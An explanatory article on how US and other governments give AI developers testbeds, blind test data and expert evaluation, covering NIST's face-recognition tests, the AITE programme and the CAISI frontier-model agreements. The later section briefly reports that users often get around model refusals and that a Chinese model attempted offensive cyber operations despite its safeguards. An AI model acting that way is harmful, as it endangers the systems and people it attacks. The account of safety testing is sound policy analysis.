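# Government Testbeds, Datasets and Expertise for AI Developers

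## What governments offer AI developers and how they decide who gets it

Public agencies in the United States, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Singapore and the European Union help developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems find out, and show others, whether their systems are safe. Some agencies test the systems on data the developers have never seen. Others lend experts, publish testing software, open laboratories and test tracks, or supervise trials with real customers. Taking part is usually voluntary and often free. Much of the help is scarce, and the agency offering it usually chooses which developers receive it. An agency's legal freedom to decide whom to help, with what and on what terms is called agency discretion.

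### Why developers need help, and why governments give it

Most modern AI learns its behaviour from data, so developers cannot calculate in advance whether it will work, as an engineer can calculate from drawings whether a bridge will carry a load. They have to test it, and a test covers only the conditions under which it was run. Huang (2022), in *Creating an AI Testbed for Government*, gives the example of AI for detecting a collapsed lung, which was highly accurate at one clinical site but did worse at a second, where the patients were different. Huang also points out that designers often cannot explain why such a system failed, and often cannot tell whether a successful one worked for the right reasons.

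A developer with records from only the first site could not have found that fault, and privacy law makes other hospitals' records hard to get. Some of the knowledge developers lack is secret. A company cannot easily judge whether its chatbot would help somebody build a nuclear weapon, because the people who can judge the answers hold security clearances. Facilities are also expensive, and a maker of driverless cars needs a place with junctions, slip roads and bad weather where a mistake hurts nobody. Sometimes a developer cannot tell what it has to prove. The Eno Center for Transportation's *DOT Releases Version 3.0 of Autonomous Vehicle Guidance* (2018) explained that American safety standards still made it illegal to sell a car without a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors. Anyone designing a car with no human driver therefore faced rules written for cars that had one.

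Governments already have some of what AI developers lack, especially classified knowledge. There is also an economic case for public help. The U.S. Department of Transportation's 2018 guidance on automated vehicles, *Preparing for the Future of Transportation*, says that public research money is often justified where the returns are uncertain, distant or difficult to capture. Test methods fit that description fairly well, because when a firm pays for a good one and publishes it, its rivals benefit without paying. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays the economist Sam Peltzman's observation that large, established drug companies bear the cost of proving a medicine safe far more easily than small innovators do. Public help with the proof could narrow that gap, if it reaches the small firms. An agency that hosts tests also learns about a technology it may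 later have to regulate.

In *Automated Vehicle Proving Grounds*, a report to Congress, the U.S. Department of Transportation also argued that significant federal support was unnecessary because companies were putting tens of billions of dollars into automated vehicles and testing them in many states. This is a fair reply to the concern that too little testing takes place, but a weaker one to the complaint that companies keep the results to themselves.

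### The kinds of help

A testbed is a facility or software environment equipped to test a system under controlled and repeatable conditions. A track for automated vehicles is one example. According to Huang, a testbed normally also has its own subject experts, who carry out the evaluations.

Agencies also supply data for testing and training models. Developers learn most about a model from blind test data, which the tester withholds so that the model cannot have trained on it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency with no power to regulate AI, tests face recognition software this way. Developers need direct access to training data, so agencies release it. In 2017, the US National Institutes of Health published more than 100,000 chest X-rays for researchers to build models on. An agency cannot use published data as a blind test, because models may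 already have trained on it.

Governments also offer computing power. The EU's joint supercomputing body, EuroHPC, gives start-ups time on public machines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers expert advice by commenting in writing on a medical device maker's planned studies before the company applies for permission to sell. Huang's example of testing software is GARD, a free toolkit that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, uses to teach developers to defend their models against deliberate attacks, such as tampering with the training data. In January 2022, Huang thought it was too early to know how well the toolkit worked.

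The value of this help to a developer depends a good deal on whether it counts towards a legal duty or only informs the developer. In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone sells it, and official track tests can form part of the approval. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, an arrangement that the U.S. Department of Transportation reaffirmed in its 2018 guidance, so tests at a public track may teach them a lot but satisfy no requirement. The FDA's letters fall somewhere between these cases. They do not bind the agency to approve anything, but a company that follows the advice has reason to expect that the FDA will accept the study design. Developers lose more by being shut out when the help counts for more legally, and it also matters more whether the agency providing it is strict.

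### Ways of sharing it out

The simplest rule is to give everyone access. DARPA can do this with its toolkit because one developer's use of software leaves no less for others. But when a biological weapons specialist spends an afternoon on one company's model, no other company can use that time, and the agency cannot copy specialists as it can software. Test tracks and supercomputers can also serve only so many users at once, though a government with money can expand them faster than it can train experts.

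Many programmes combine resources that anyone can share with resources that must be rationed. An agency may publish its software and then find that small firms cannot run it without help from its staff. Agencies also have to ration blind test data. The file does not wear out, but the agency has to run every test itself to keep it secret, and each round of results gives developers another hint about what is in it.

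When an agency can't serve every applicant, it can accept them in the order they apply. This takes little judgement and leaves little room for favouritism, but it gives an advantage to firms that hear of a programme early and have staff free to fill in forms. The agency can also hold a competition against published criteria, which lets it pick the applicants whose work could benefit the public most. Outsiders can check its choice only if it also publishes its reasons. Or it can reserve places for a priority group, usually small companies. EU law does this for regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator supervises and advises a firm for a limited time while it develops or tests a product. The law also requires that access to the sandboxes be broad and equal.

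The remaining method is private negotiation between an agency and a developer. It is common with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. There are decent reasons for this, because few companies make such models and an agency that tests one before release sees trade secrets. However, because the agency applies no set criteria, a company that gets no agreement has no basis for an appeal.

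### Ten proving grounds

A small American programme shows how a competition with published criteria can still go wrong. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Solicitation of Proposals for Designation of Automated Vehicle Proving Grounds Pilot* (2016), issued that November, invited test tracks, cities, campuses and others to apply for the title of "Automated Vehicle Proving Ground". Every applicant had to name a safety officer and commit to sharing safety data from its tests. The Department would also consider safety planning, research capacity, past investment and readiness to open by January 2018, but it did not assign weights to these criteria. Staff would check the applications, senior officials would forward some to the Secretary of Transportation, taking account of geographical spread and minority institutions, and the Secretary would choose. The title brought no federal money, but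 its holders would form a "Community of Practice" and learn from one another.

Sixty-four applicants met the 19 December deadline, which fell less than three weeks after the notice appeared in the Federal Register. On 19 January 2017 the U.S. Department of Transportation (2017) announced ten winners, among them the city of Pittsburgh with a Pennsylvania research institute, the US Army's Aberdeen Test Center and the North Carolina Turnpike Authority. Fortune (2017) reported that this was Secretary Anthony Foxx's last day in office. A new administration took over the next day.

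On 4 October 2018 the new leadership of the U.S. Department of Transportation cancelled the designations of the ten sites announced in 2017. The Department wrote in its guidance that, with so much testing in so many places, it had no reason to prefer some sites to others or "to pick winners and losers". When the House of Representatives asked whether to add more sites from the original applicants, the Department replied in its report to Congress that the 2017 announcement had given no reasons for preferring the ten to other highly rated applicants, and that it "cannot justify why some of these sites were chosen over others". None of the ten had signed the data-sharing agreement or shared any test data with the Department, and the Community of Practice had never formed.

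This assessment calls for some caution because it is an administration's judgement of its predecessor. The Department says that it took no action to support the ten sites, so it can hardly blame the programme's failure on the sites alone. The lack of reasons for the selection, however, is clear from the press release of January 2017, which lists the winners and describes the criteria in general terms. A losing applicant could not tell from it why they had lost.

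The Department's proving ground designation originally came with no money, but Congress attached funding to it fourteen months later. In March 2018, through the statement accompanying the U.S. House of Representatives' *Transportation, Housing and Urban Development, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2018* (2018), Congress directed the Department to spend at least $60 million on demonstrations of automated driving, with at least $20 million going to "entities designated as automated vehicle proving grounds". The Department then withdrew the designation and promised to consider all applicants, and the Eno Center for Transportation questioned how that could be consistent with Congress's instructions. The Department eventually awarded nearly $60 million to eight projects in seven states, according to Informed Infrastructure's *U.S. Secretary of Transportation Announces Automated Driving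 System Demonstration Grant Winners*.

Giving a title to one applicant doesn't prevent the Department from giving it to others. It could have given the title to all 64 applicants, or to every one that met the mandatory criteria, at almost no cost. The title was valuable because the Department chose to limit how many applicants received it.

### Regulatory capture

The University of Chicago economist George Stigler offered a theory of why such lists attract interest. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and runs mainly for the industry's benefit. Powerful industries seldom ask the state for cash, he reasoned, because cash draws in newcomers who then share it. A subsidy is worth having only if "the list of beneficiaries can be limited by an acceptable device", so established firms prefer rules that keep rivals out.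 One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start up since its creation in 1938. Voters put up with this because voting on each such question would take far too much effort, so they leave it to representatives with wide discretion.

The proving grounds partly fit Stigler's theory, because a list drawn up for one purpose later limited who could share in public money. But there is no sign that the ten sites arranged this, and the theory often lacks such evidence. Stigler's own statistical test has the same weakness. Stigler compared the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s and found looser limits where farmers owned more lorries, where lorries threatened railways less and where roads were better. These factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheeled lorries. The first two suggest interest-group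 influence, but a state that was simply protecting its roads would also allow heavier lorries where roads were better.

Stigler's article has become the standard reference for "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase. Later writers have narrowed his claim. A broadly admiring ProMarket essay, written fifty years on, gives as its first criticism that Stigler "overclaims". Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006), a survey of the theory and evidence, covers subtler routes to influence than the purchase of favourable rules. These include the revolving door, through which staff move between agency and industry, and informational lobbying, in which firms sway officials through what they choose to tell them.

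Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that critics allege capture far more often than they prove it. Critics often cite an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to fight the new federal railway commission because it would increasingly take the railways' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that this was one interested party's prediction and is not evidence of what the commission later did. Under their definition, which Carleton University's *Regulatory Capture* reproduces, regulation is captured only when the industry's own intent or action consistently or repeatedly turns it away from the public interest and towards the industry's. A single bad decision or plain incompetence therefore does not qualify.

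Theories about how industry influences regulators only partly fit the agencies that help AI developers. Several of these agencies, including NIST, have no binding rules to relax, but they could still favor companies in deciding whom to test, how hard to test and what to publish. They also depend on industry for expertise, which is a concern the Richmond Fed raises about regulators. It notes that regulators may hire from the firms they oversee to gain expertise, and that a close relationship can skew an agency's conduct without anyone intending it. An agency that tests frontier models needs people who understand them, and most of those people work for the companies that build them.

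Capture is only one of the risks. Access can be unfair without any industry pressure, for example when an outgoing minister rushes the decision. A list of who applied, who got in and why would help reveal this. An agency that has spent months advising a company may also come to see the product as partly its own work and become lenient. This risk is the closest to capture proper and is harder to detect than unfair access. Evidence could come from comparing how the agency treats firms it helped with how it treats similar firms it did not. Finally, the help itself may be poor or biased, even if the agency distributes it fairly. A public test set built from one hospital's patients, for example, would have passed the collapsed-lung software that failed elsewhere.

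Fixing one of these problems can worsen another. Publishing a dataset or testing tool for anyone to use free of charge removes any question of favouritism, but if it has a blind spot, every developer who relies on it inherits the same one.

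## Blind tests at the US standards institute

NIST has tested face recognition software on photographs withheld from developers since 2000, and in July 2026 it opened a similar service for other kinds of AI model. Developers anywhere can enter the face tests for free, and NIST publishes every entrant's results. The newer service has equally open entry rules, but for now it can test very few models.

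### How a blind test works

The agency first collects test items, such as pairs of photographs, and records the right answer to each. It publishes a description of the task and the scoring, but not the items. A developer then submits its model in a form that the agency can run on its own computers, so the developer never sees the items, even after the test. The agency runs the model on every item, compares its answers with the recorded ones, and publishes the error rates.

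This secrecy guards against contamination, in which test items get into a model's training data. Contamination inflates the model's score, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* explains. It can happen without cheating, because developers train large models on text and images from across the internet, where published tests are usually available.

Suppose a model can answer 70% of questions of a certain kind, and a test contains 1,000 of them. Without contamination, the model gets about 700 right. Now suppose that 200 of the questions were in its training data and it has memorised the answers. It gets all 200 right, plus 70% of the other 800, which is 560. Its score is now 760, or 76%, although it is no better at questions it has not seen. It would rank above a rival that scored 74% without contamination. The usual margin of error, here about three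 percentage points either way, is too small to cover the six-point increase because it allows only for luck in the choice of questions.

When an agency hides its test questions, outsiders can't find and report mistakes in the answer key, so everyone depends on the agency's own checks. The protection that hiding the questions provides also weakens with use, because a developer who submits one version after another can keep whichever changes raise the score. An agency can slow this down by limiting how often each developer may submit and by bringing in new data from time to time. NIST does both in its face tests.

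### Entering the face recognition tests

Face recognition software does two main jobs. One-to-one matching compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person, as at a passport gate. One-to-many matching searches a database for one face, as when police look for a suspect. NIST has run its Face Recognition Vendor Test since 2000, at first in rounds every two to four years. Companies began asking for more frequent tests as the technology improved, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), and in 2017 NIST told developers they could submit one-to-one software at any time.

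Any organisation worldwide can enter at no charge under NIST's *Concept, Evaluation Plan and API*, though preparing a submission takes engineering time. Typically, as in NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, a test on video, the developer wraps its software in a standard interface, runs it through a validation package, encrypts it and gives NIST a download link. For one-to-many matching, NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) requires ink signatures sent by post with business cards attached, and rules out applications from free e-mail addresses. The software need not be on sale, but it must be stable. NIST tests submissions in the order they arrive, and its *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016) limits developers to one submission every four months in the main tracks.

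Developers may not take part anonymously. A developer can withdraw until NIST receives the software, but after that NIST publishes the result under the developer's name, good or bad. A company therefore cannot release only a flattering score, as it might if it had hired a laboratory to run the test privately. In return, NIST agrees to protect the software as confidential business information and not to share it without permission. Under the agreement, taking part earns no special consideration for future contracts.

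These terms leave officials little room to favour anybody. They matter commercially because many public and private buyers expect a NIST evaluation and some contracts require one, as Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* explains. If NIST charged heavily or picked its participants, it would in effect be choosing who could compete for that business. Instead, an unknown firm can get the same measurement as an established one. One such firm, TrueSight Laboratories, appeared to have no website when its software reached the top five in several one-to-many tests in September 2026, according to Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*. Buyers could also see from the results that its performance fell on the largest databases.

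### Errors by race, sex and age

The best-known product of these tests is a study of whether face recognition works equally well for everyone. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers, which NIST described as a majority of the industry, on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four American government collections: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots included a record of race. For the other photographs, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute, limiting the analysis to 24 countries with little history of long-distance immigration.

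They counted false positives, where the software takes two different people for the same person, and false negatives, where it fails to recognise one person in two photographs. The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the operator sets the threshold that the score must reach to count as a match. Both error rates depend on this threshold, and nearly all real systems use the same one for everybody. If the software tends to give higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group than from another, the first group will have a higher false positive rate. Grother and colleagues criticised earlier academic studies for comparing groups at equal false positive rates, which hides this difference.

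False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. In a hypothetical case, a system might wrongly match one pair of strangers in 100,000 in one group and one in 1,000 in another. With the immigration application photographs, false positives were most common among people from West and East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. With the mugshots, they were most common among American Indians. False positives were also more common among women than men, and among children and old people than the middle-aged. False negative rates varied much less, usually by a factor below three.

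A false positive at a passport gate may let an impostor through, while one in a police search may put an innocent person under suspicion. In one-to-many searches of 1.6 million mugshots, African American women had higher rates of false positives. But some of the most accurate one-to-many algorithms showed no detectable difference between groups, so a buyer who read the results could avoid much of the problem.

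The study did not investigate causes, but several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces. Grother took the results for Asian algorithms as an encouraging sign that more varied training data might help.

An industry association replied that the worst algorithms were so poor that neither government nor industry would use them, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics group comes out swinging after NIST face scan report*. The reply has some merit, since the more accurate algorithms did tend to perform more equally across groups. But Grother and colleagues found the differences in false positives across many of the algorithms, not just the worst ones. They also pointed out that most organisations run a single algorithm and need to know how that one behaves.

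Few developers could have done this study themselves, because most do not have millions of official photographs labelled by age, sex and origin. The study is also some evidence against capture of NIST by industry. NIST published unwelcome findings about most of the industry it served, including more than 1,200 pages of charts with results for each algorithm.

### Whose photographs they were

NIST's face tests used photographs of people who had not volunteered for them. Nikki Stevens, Jacqueline Wernimont and Os Keyes traced the images through public documents and freedom of information requests. They found visa applicants from Mexico and elsewhere, people under arrest, people who had since died, and exploited children, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals*. The FBI supplied one mugshot collection, which contained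 pictures taken before any trial. Black people made up 47.5% of that collection, compared with 12.6% of the American population.

Jennifer Huergo, NIST's director of media relations, replied that other agencies had collected the data for their own missions and that NIST had used it "in accordance with Human Subject Protection review and applicable regulations". She said NIST's programme had helped the Department of Homeland Security judge software for its investigations into child exploitation, and that the Department had kept the images of exploited children and never transferred any to NIST.

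This addresses the concern about where the most sensitive pictures are kept and who can see them, but not the complaint about consent, because photographs can pass a legal review even if their subjects never agreed to their use. NIST also released some of its face datasets for anyone to download.

The demographic study did not use the images of exploited children, but it relied on mugshots and visa photographs, and nobody could have measured the differences on such a scale without pictures of that kind. Stevens and her colleagues wanted stricter regulation of face recognition more than better or more varied test data. Somebody who thinks police and border agencies will use the technology in any case has good reason to want its errors measured, but somebody who thinks they should not use it will see little benefit to the people in the photographs from making it more accurate. NIST has not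 changed its practice much. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reported that a recent age estimation test included a comparison using 917,582 mugshots.

### The face tests in late 2026

NIST has since renamed the programme and split it in two. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers matching, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers other judgements about pictures of faces. NIST's *FRTE/FATE/IREX Submission Form* includes tracks for estimating age, assessing image quality and detecting "morphs", pictures that blend two people's faces.

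In October and November 2026, NIST listed 38 new or updated submissions for one-to-one matching, 13 of them from first-time developers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*. Four developers tied for first place on mugshots. Their software failed to match images of the same person in 0.20% of cases, at a threshold that allowed one false match in 100,000. Twelve more developers were at 0.21%. Paravision, one of the four leaders, was on its 23rd submission.

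The leaders have almost no room to improve on mugshots, which are clear, front-facing pictures, but results still vary on harder pictures. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* reports that one newcomer missed 0.53% of matches between kiosk and border-crossing photographs, while the next best missed about 3.7%. The title also indicates that differences between demographic groups persisted seven years after the study.

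NIST closed its face tests in the summer of 2025 to upgrade its computers and add datasets, as Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reported. It then closed the one-to-many test for all of November 2026 to add pictures from more cameras, of more varied quality, and with longer gaps between photographs of the same person.

NIST also set an entry standard for the reopening on 30 November. A developer new to one-to-many testing must first enter the one-to-one test. Its algorithm must miss no more than 2.5% of true matches between visa and border photographs, at a threshold that allows one false match in a million. About three in ten of the algorithms with a published result fall short, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*. NIST's announcement did not require existing participants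 to qualify.

The new rule is mild, though it looks like the kind Stigler warned about because it applies to newcomers and not to established firms. The best algorithms miss about 0.14% on that task, a developer needs only one algorithm that qualifies, and a firm that fails can try again. NIST had required a minimum accuracy since 2019 without giving a figure, so the new rule leaves less to its discretion.

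A bill in Congress proposed a more direct restriction, barring Chinese and Russian companies from the tests, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*. Chinese participation evidently continued, as Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition identification tests reopen with new entry rules* reported that a Chinese company was among those that did well in the last one-to-many results before the November pause.

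### The AI Technology Evaluation

On 27 July 2026, NIST (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which applies the same method to AI models more generally. Developers submit models, as in the face tests, but outsiders can now also supply the data. They contribute a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, and NIST reports how well leading models do. A hospital, for example, might learn which model reads its scans best without building its own test. A model provider learns how its model compares with others on the same data.

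The first three tasks all involve looking at images:

| Test | Size | What the model must judge | Example model's score | Score without looking at the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum Dot Control | 641 images | How likely it is that an image shows no dot, one dot or two | 0.27 | 0.22 at most |
| Human Genome Variant Curation | 10,000 images | Whether a list of genetic variants is entirely correct | 0.56 | 0.5 |
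| Public Safety Visual Event Recognition | 3,000 sets of three video frames | Whether an incident is taking place | 0.069 | 1 |

Lower scores are better in all three. The example scores come from NIST's *AITE Test Results*, where the only entry is an unidentified model labelled "Example Model 1". NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the model as open-source and released in autumn 2025.

Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons, and physicists have to tune them by adjusting voltages. The images in NIST's *Quantum Dot Control* (2026) are pieces of the charts they use to do this tuning. The model gives a probability for each of the three possible states, and its score is the average squared error. A program that gave every image a probability of one third for each state would score 0.22 at worst, a better score than the example model's.

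The example model did no better on genetics. In NIST's *Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026), the model is given a picture of sequencing data from a difficult stretch of the genome and a list of variants, places where the DNA supposedly differs from a reference. It has to decide whether the whole list is right. The score is the average of the error rates for accepting bad lists and for rejecting good ones. The example model scored 0.56, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

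The third task involves video, where privacy has long been an obstacle. Privacy concerns limited what the test footage could show in an earlier NIST project on video analysis for emergency services, according to Route Fifty's *NIST tackles video analytics for public safety* (2021). The new test uses scripted scenes filmed mostly from a distance, which largely avoids the objection raised against the face tests, but staged incidents may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

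The example model did far better on this task, but the scoring is peculiar. NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) sets the cost of a false alarm at 20 times the cost of a missed incident. It also assumes that only 1% of scenes contain an incident, so that quiet scenes are 99 times as common. Multiplying the two gives the formula:

score = miss rate + 1,980 × false alarm rate

A detector that caught every incident but raised a false alarm in one out of 1,000 quiet scenes would score 1.98 and rank below a detector that never raised the alarm, which would score 1. A single false alarm among the 3,000 test items would have added at least 0.66 to the example model's score. The model scored 0.069, so it must have raised none and missed about 7% of incidents.

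The further factor of 20 is hard to reconcile with NIST's warning, in the same document, that a slow response can lead to deaths. Dispatchers have limited time, and a system that keeps raising false alarms is useless to them, but the formula already allows for the rarity of incidents. NIST may have printed the two penalties the wrong way round, in which case the multiplier would be about 5 instead of 1,980. Outsiders can raise this question because NIST publishes the scoring rules, but they have no such check on the hidden answers. Four experts reviewed the labels for the quantum images and an expert spot-checked the genetic data, but the specification for the video test mentions no second check on its annotators' work.

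### Who gets into AITE

The programme's road map (NIST, 2026) begins with three tests and results from one model, then sets out four phases of growth. In the first, NIST will accept "a very limited number" of further tests and models while it works out how to collaborate with outsiders. In the second, it will accept a small number of each and try more varied tasks. In the third, it will accept a large number, and the fourth is open-ended growth. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests, full automation, and enough security to hold government data that is sensitive but not classified. It gives no dates, and says the timing depends on capacity and how many people want to take part.

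Anyone who accepts the rules may apply. NIST will test models on a first-come, first-served basis in every phase. At least in the early phases, it will choose data providers based on how easy their tests would be to add and how much impact they would have.

A queue works fairly well for models, since they all go through the same tests and NIST does not have to judge which deserve attention. As usual, those who hear of the programme early will have an advantage, which will matter most in the first phase, when there are very few places. Datasets differ too much for a queue to make sense. If NIST took the first ten it received, it might end up with ten versions of the same problem.

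The choice of data still matters more, because it determines what AITE measures. "Ease" is likely to favour organisations that already have clean, well-labelled data and the staff to prepare it. "Impact" could mean scientific value, commercial demand or public safety. NIST has not published how it will weigh ease against impact, and the 2016 proving ground competition had the same weakness.

The road map also leaves gaps that could become awkward when data comes from outside. It sets no rule on whether the people described in a dataset must have consented. It does not address companies that supply a dataset and then enter a model, although they would already have the answers.

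### What a score is worth

NIST will publish a leaderboard listing each model's name and its scores with their margins of uncertainty. There is no pass mark. NIST states in the Q&A for its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* that its reports are not endorsements of any product. Similarly, a company that cites its results from the face tests must add a statement that NIST is not endorsing it.

A developer who needs to show compliance with a law therefore gets evidence, not a certificate. It is good evidence of its kind, because a neutral body produced it using questions the developer had not seen, but the regulator or the court decides whether it satisfies a legal duty. The public leaderboard also carries a risk for the developer, since customers and regulators can see a poor score.

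Companies are tempted to claim more than NIST tested. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French face recognition company, announced that it had come first in most of NIST's one-to-many tests and in the "top tier" for fairness in false positives. It said its customers could therefore "be confident that they comply with the most demanding AI regulations in the world". But NIST had measured error rates on its own photographs, and compliance may also depend on what a customer uses the software for, how it sets the threshold and what its staff do with a match. Grother and colleagues advised owners of face recognition systems to measure accuracy on their own images as well.

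The same caution applies with more force to AITE, where each field so far has one dataset. NIST warns that a model should not be expected to do as well on new data and tasks. Its statistical guidance of February 2026, as summarised by Jamison (2026) in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general, and evaluators need different methods to calculate them. Keeping the test data blind makes the first figure more reliable but does not provide the second. The collapsed-lung software that failed at another hospital could have passed a blind test at the first hospital.

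Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* described AITE as focused on "AI model safety analysis", which overstates what the first tasks cover. Reading charts of quantum dots has almost no bearing on safety. The genetic task relates to safety indirectly, since laboratories use reference data of this sort to validate clinical tests. Spotting incidents on video is the most relevant to safety of the three, because a missed incident can leave someone without help. But that test covers only the model, not the dispatcher who would act on its alarms. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, which acknowledges that such tests are less effective where people are part of the system.

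None of the three tasks checks whether a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. A separate NIST unit tests frontier models for such dangers, under agreements it negotiates separately with each company.

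## The US center that tests frontier models

The NIST unit that tests frontier models began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after President Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The center has no power to demand a model or block its release, so it can test unreleased models only if their makers agree.

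### What the two sides exchange

The institute announced its first agreements on 29 August 2024, a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and another with OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release, and would work with it on ways to measure the models' abilities and reduce their risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

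On 5 May 2026 the center announced agreements with three more companies: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had also renegotiated its first two agreements to reflect instructions from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that Anthropic and OpenAI were still taking part under updated memoranda.

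Neither announcement includes the text of the agreements, so readers cannot tell from them what the renegotiation changed. In 2024 NIST wrote mostly about safety, but in 2026 it emphasized national security and the government's need to understand "the state of international AI competition". Later in May the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the three new agreements. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

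Companies frequently give the center a version of an unreleased model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. If a model refuses to help plan an attack on a power station, the tester learns that the refusal worked that time, but not whether the model could have given useful help. Users often find ways around refusals, so the government wants to know what the model can do without them.

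In return, the company gets access to specialist testers, some of whom can work with classified information. Experts from across the government may also join the tests and send comments through the TRAINS Taskforce. The company can use the comments to fix problems before release, but NIST describes any resulting product changes as voluntary.

### What the public learns

By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. NIST's announcement did not list the models, give results or break the total down by subject, though the work concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is unclear how many evaluations took place before release, since the agreements also cover assessments after release.

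The center has published only some of its evaluations in detail. In late 2024, while it was still the AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart released reports on their tests of two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Later reports have mostly covered Chinese models. They include one from September 2025 on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models and one from May 2026 on DeepSeek's V4 Pro, both of which the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites in a letter to the White House. In July 2026 the two bodies published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, as Khanna (2026) noted in a letter to Lutnick.

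DeepSeek's models and Kimi K3 are open-weight, so anyone can download and run their weights, the numbers set during training. The center could therefore test them without an agreement and owed nobody confidentiality. The reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 date from 2024, so the public can read more of the center's recent findings about foreign companies than about their American rivals.

Some information comes out through the companies' own safety documents. Transformer found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by the US center. Outsiders cannot tell whether the center found little or found problems that the companies did not mention.

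There are good reasons to keep some results secret, since a report on how to make a model assist with a nerve agent would be dangerous, and testers see trade secrets. But the center could name the models it tested, say what it tested them for, and give a rough grade without revealing dangerous details or trade secrets. NIST's face recognition tests, by contrast, name every developer. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* draws a similar contrast with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the data.

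In June 2026, administration officials told the center to pause its public reports while they carried out a new executive order on testing models' cyber abilities, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked Lutnick in August to explain the decision.

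Khanna was particularly concerned that the center's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which the administration's Action Plan had told the center to study. The pause was only partial at first, since the Kimi K3 assessment came out after the June instruction. But by November, AP reported that the center had stopped publishing its research.

### Who gets an agreement

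NIST has announced agreements with five companies. Its two announcements give no criteria for choosing partners and no procedure for applying. Neither mentions Meta, which makes frontier models and signed a White House safety accord with the other developers in September 2026. The center may not have approached Meta, Meta may have refused, or the two may have an unannounced agreement.

With so few frontier developers, private negotiation is less unfair than it would be in a crowded field. Most small companies do not train frontier models and have no use for a test of whether their product could help build a chemical weapon. But a small company with a specialised biology model might have a use for one, and it would have to persuade the center to spend scarce staff time on it without knowing what the center looks for. In October 2025, OpenAI, which already had an agreement, asked the government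 to have the center develop a strategy for working with start-ups. The request suggests the existing arrangements did not serve start-ups well.

Exclusion would matter more if an evaluation brought commercial benefits, as it would under a proposal OpenAI made in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026), a blueprint for federal legislation, would prohibit the use of frontier systems on government devices unless they had gone through a recognised safety evaluation. In a commentary of the same title for the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) compares the blueprint's evaluation and audit requirements to a "tollbooth" for any start-up about to reach the frontier. Khan argues that the burden depends on how capable a model must be before the rules apply and on who pays, both of which the blueprint leaves open.

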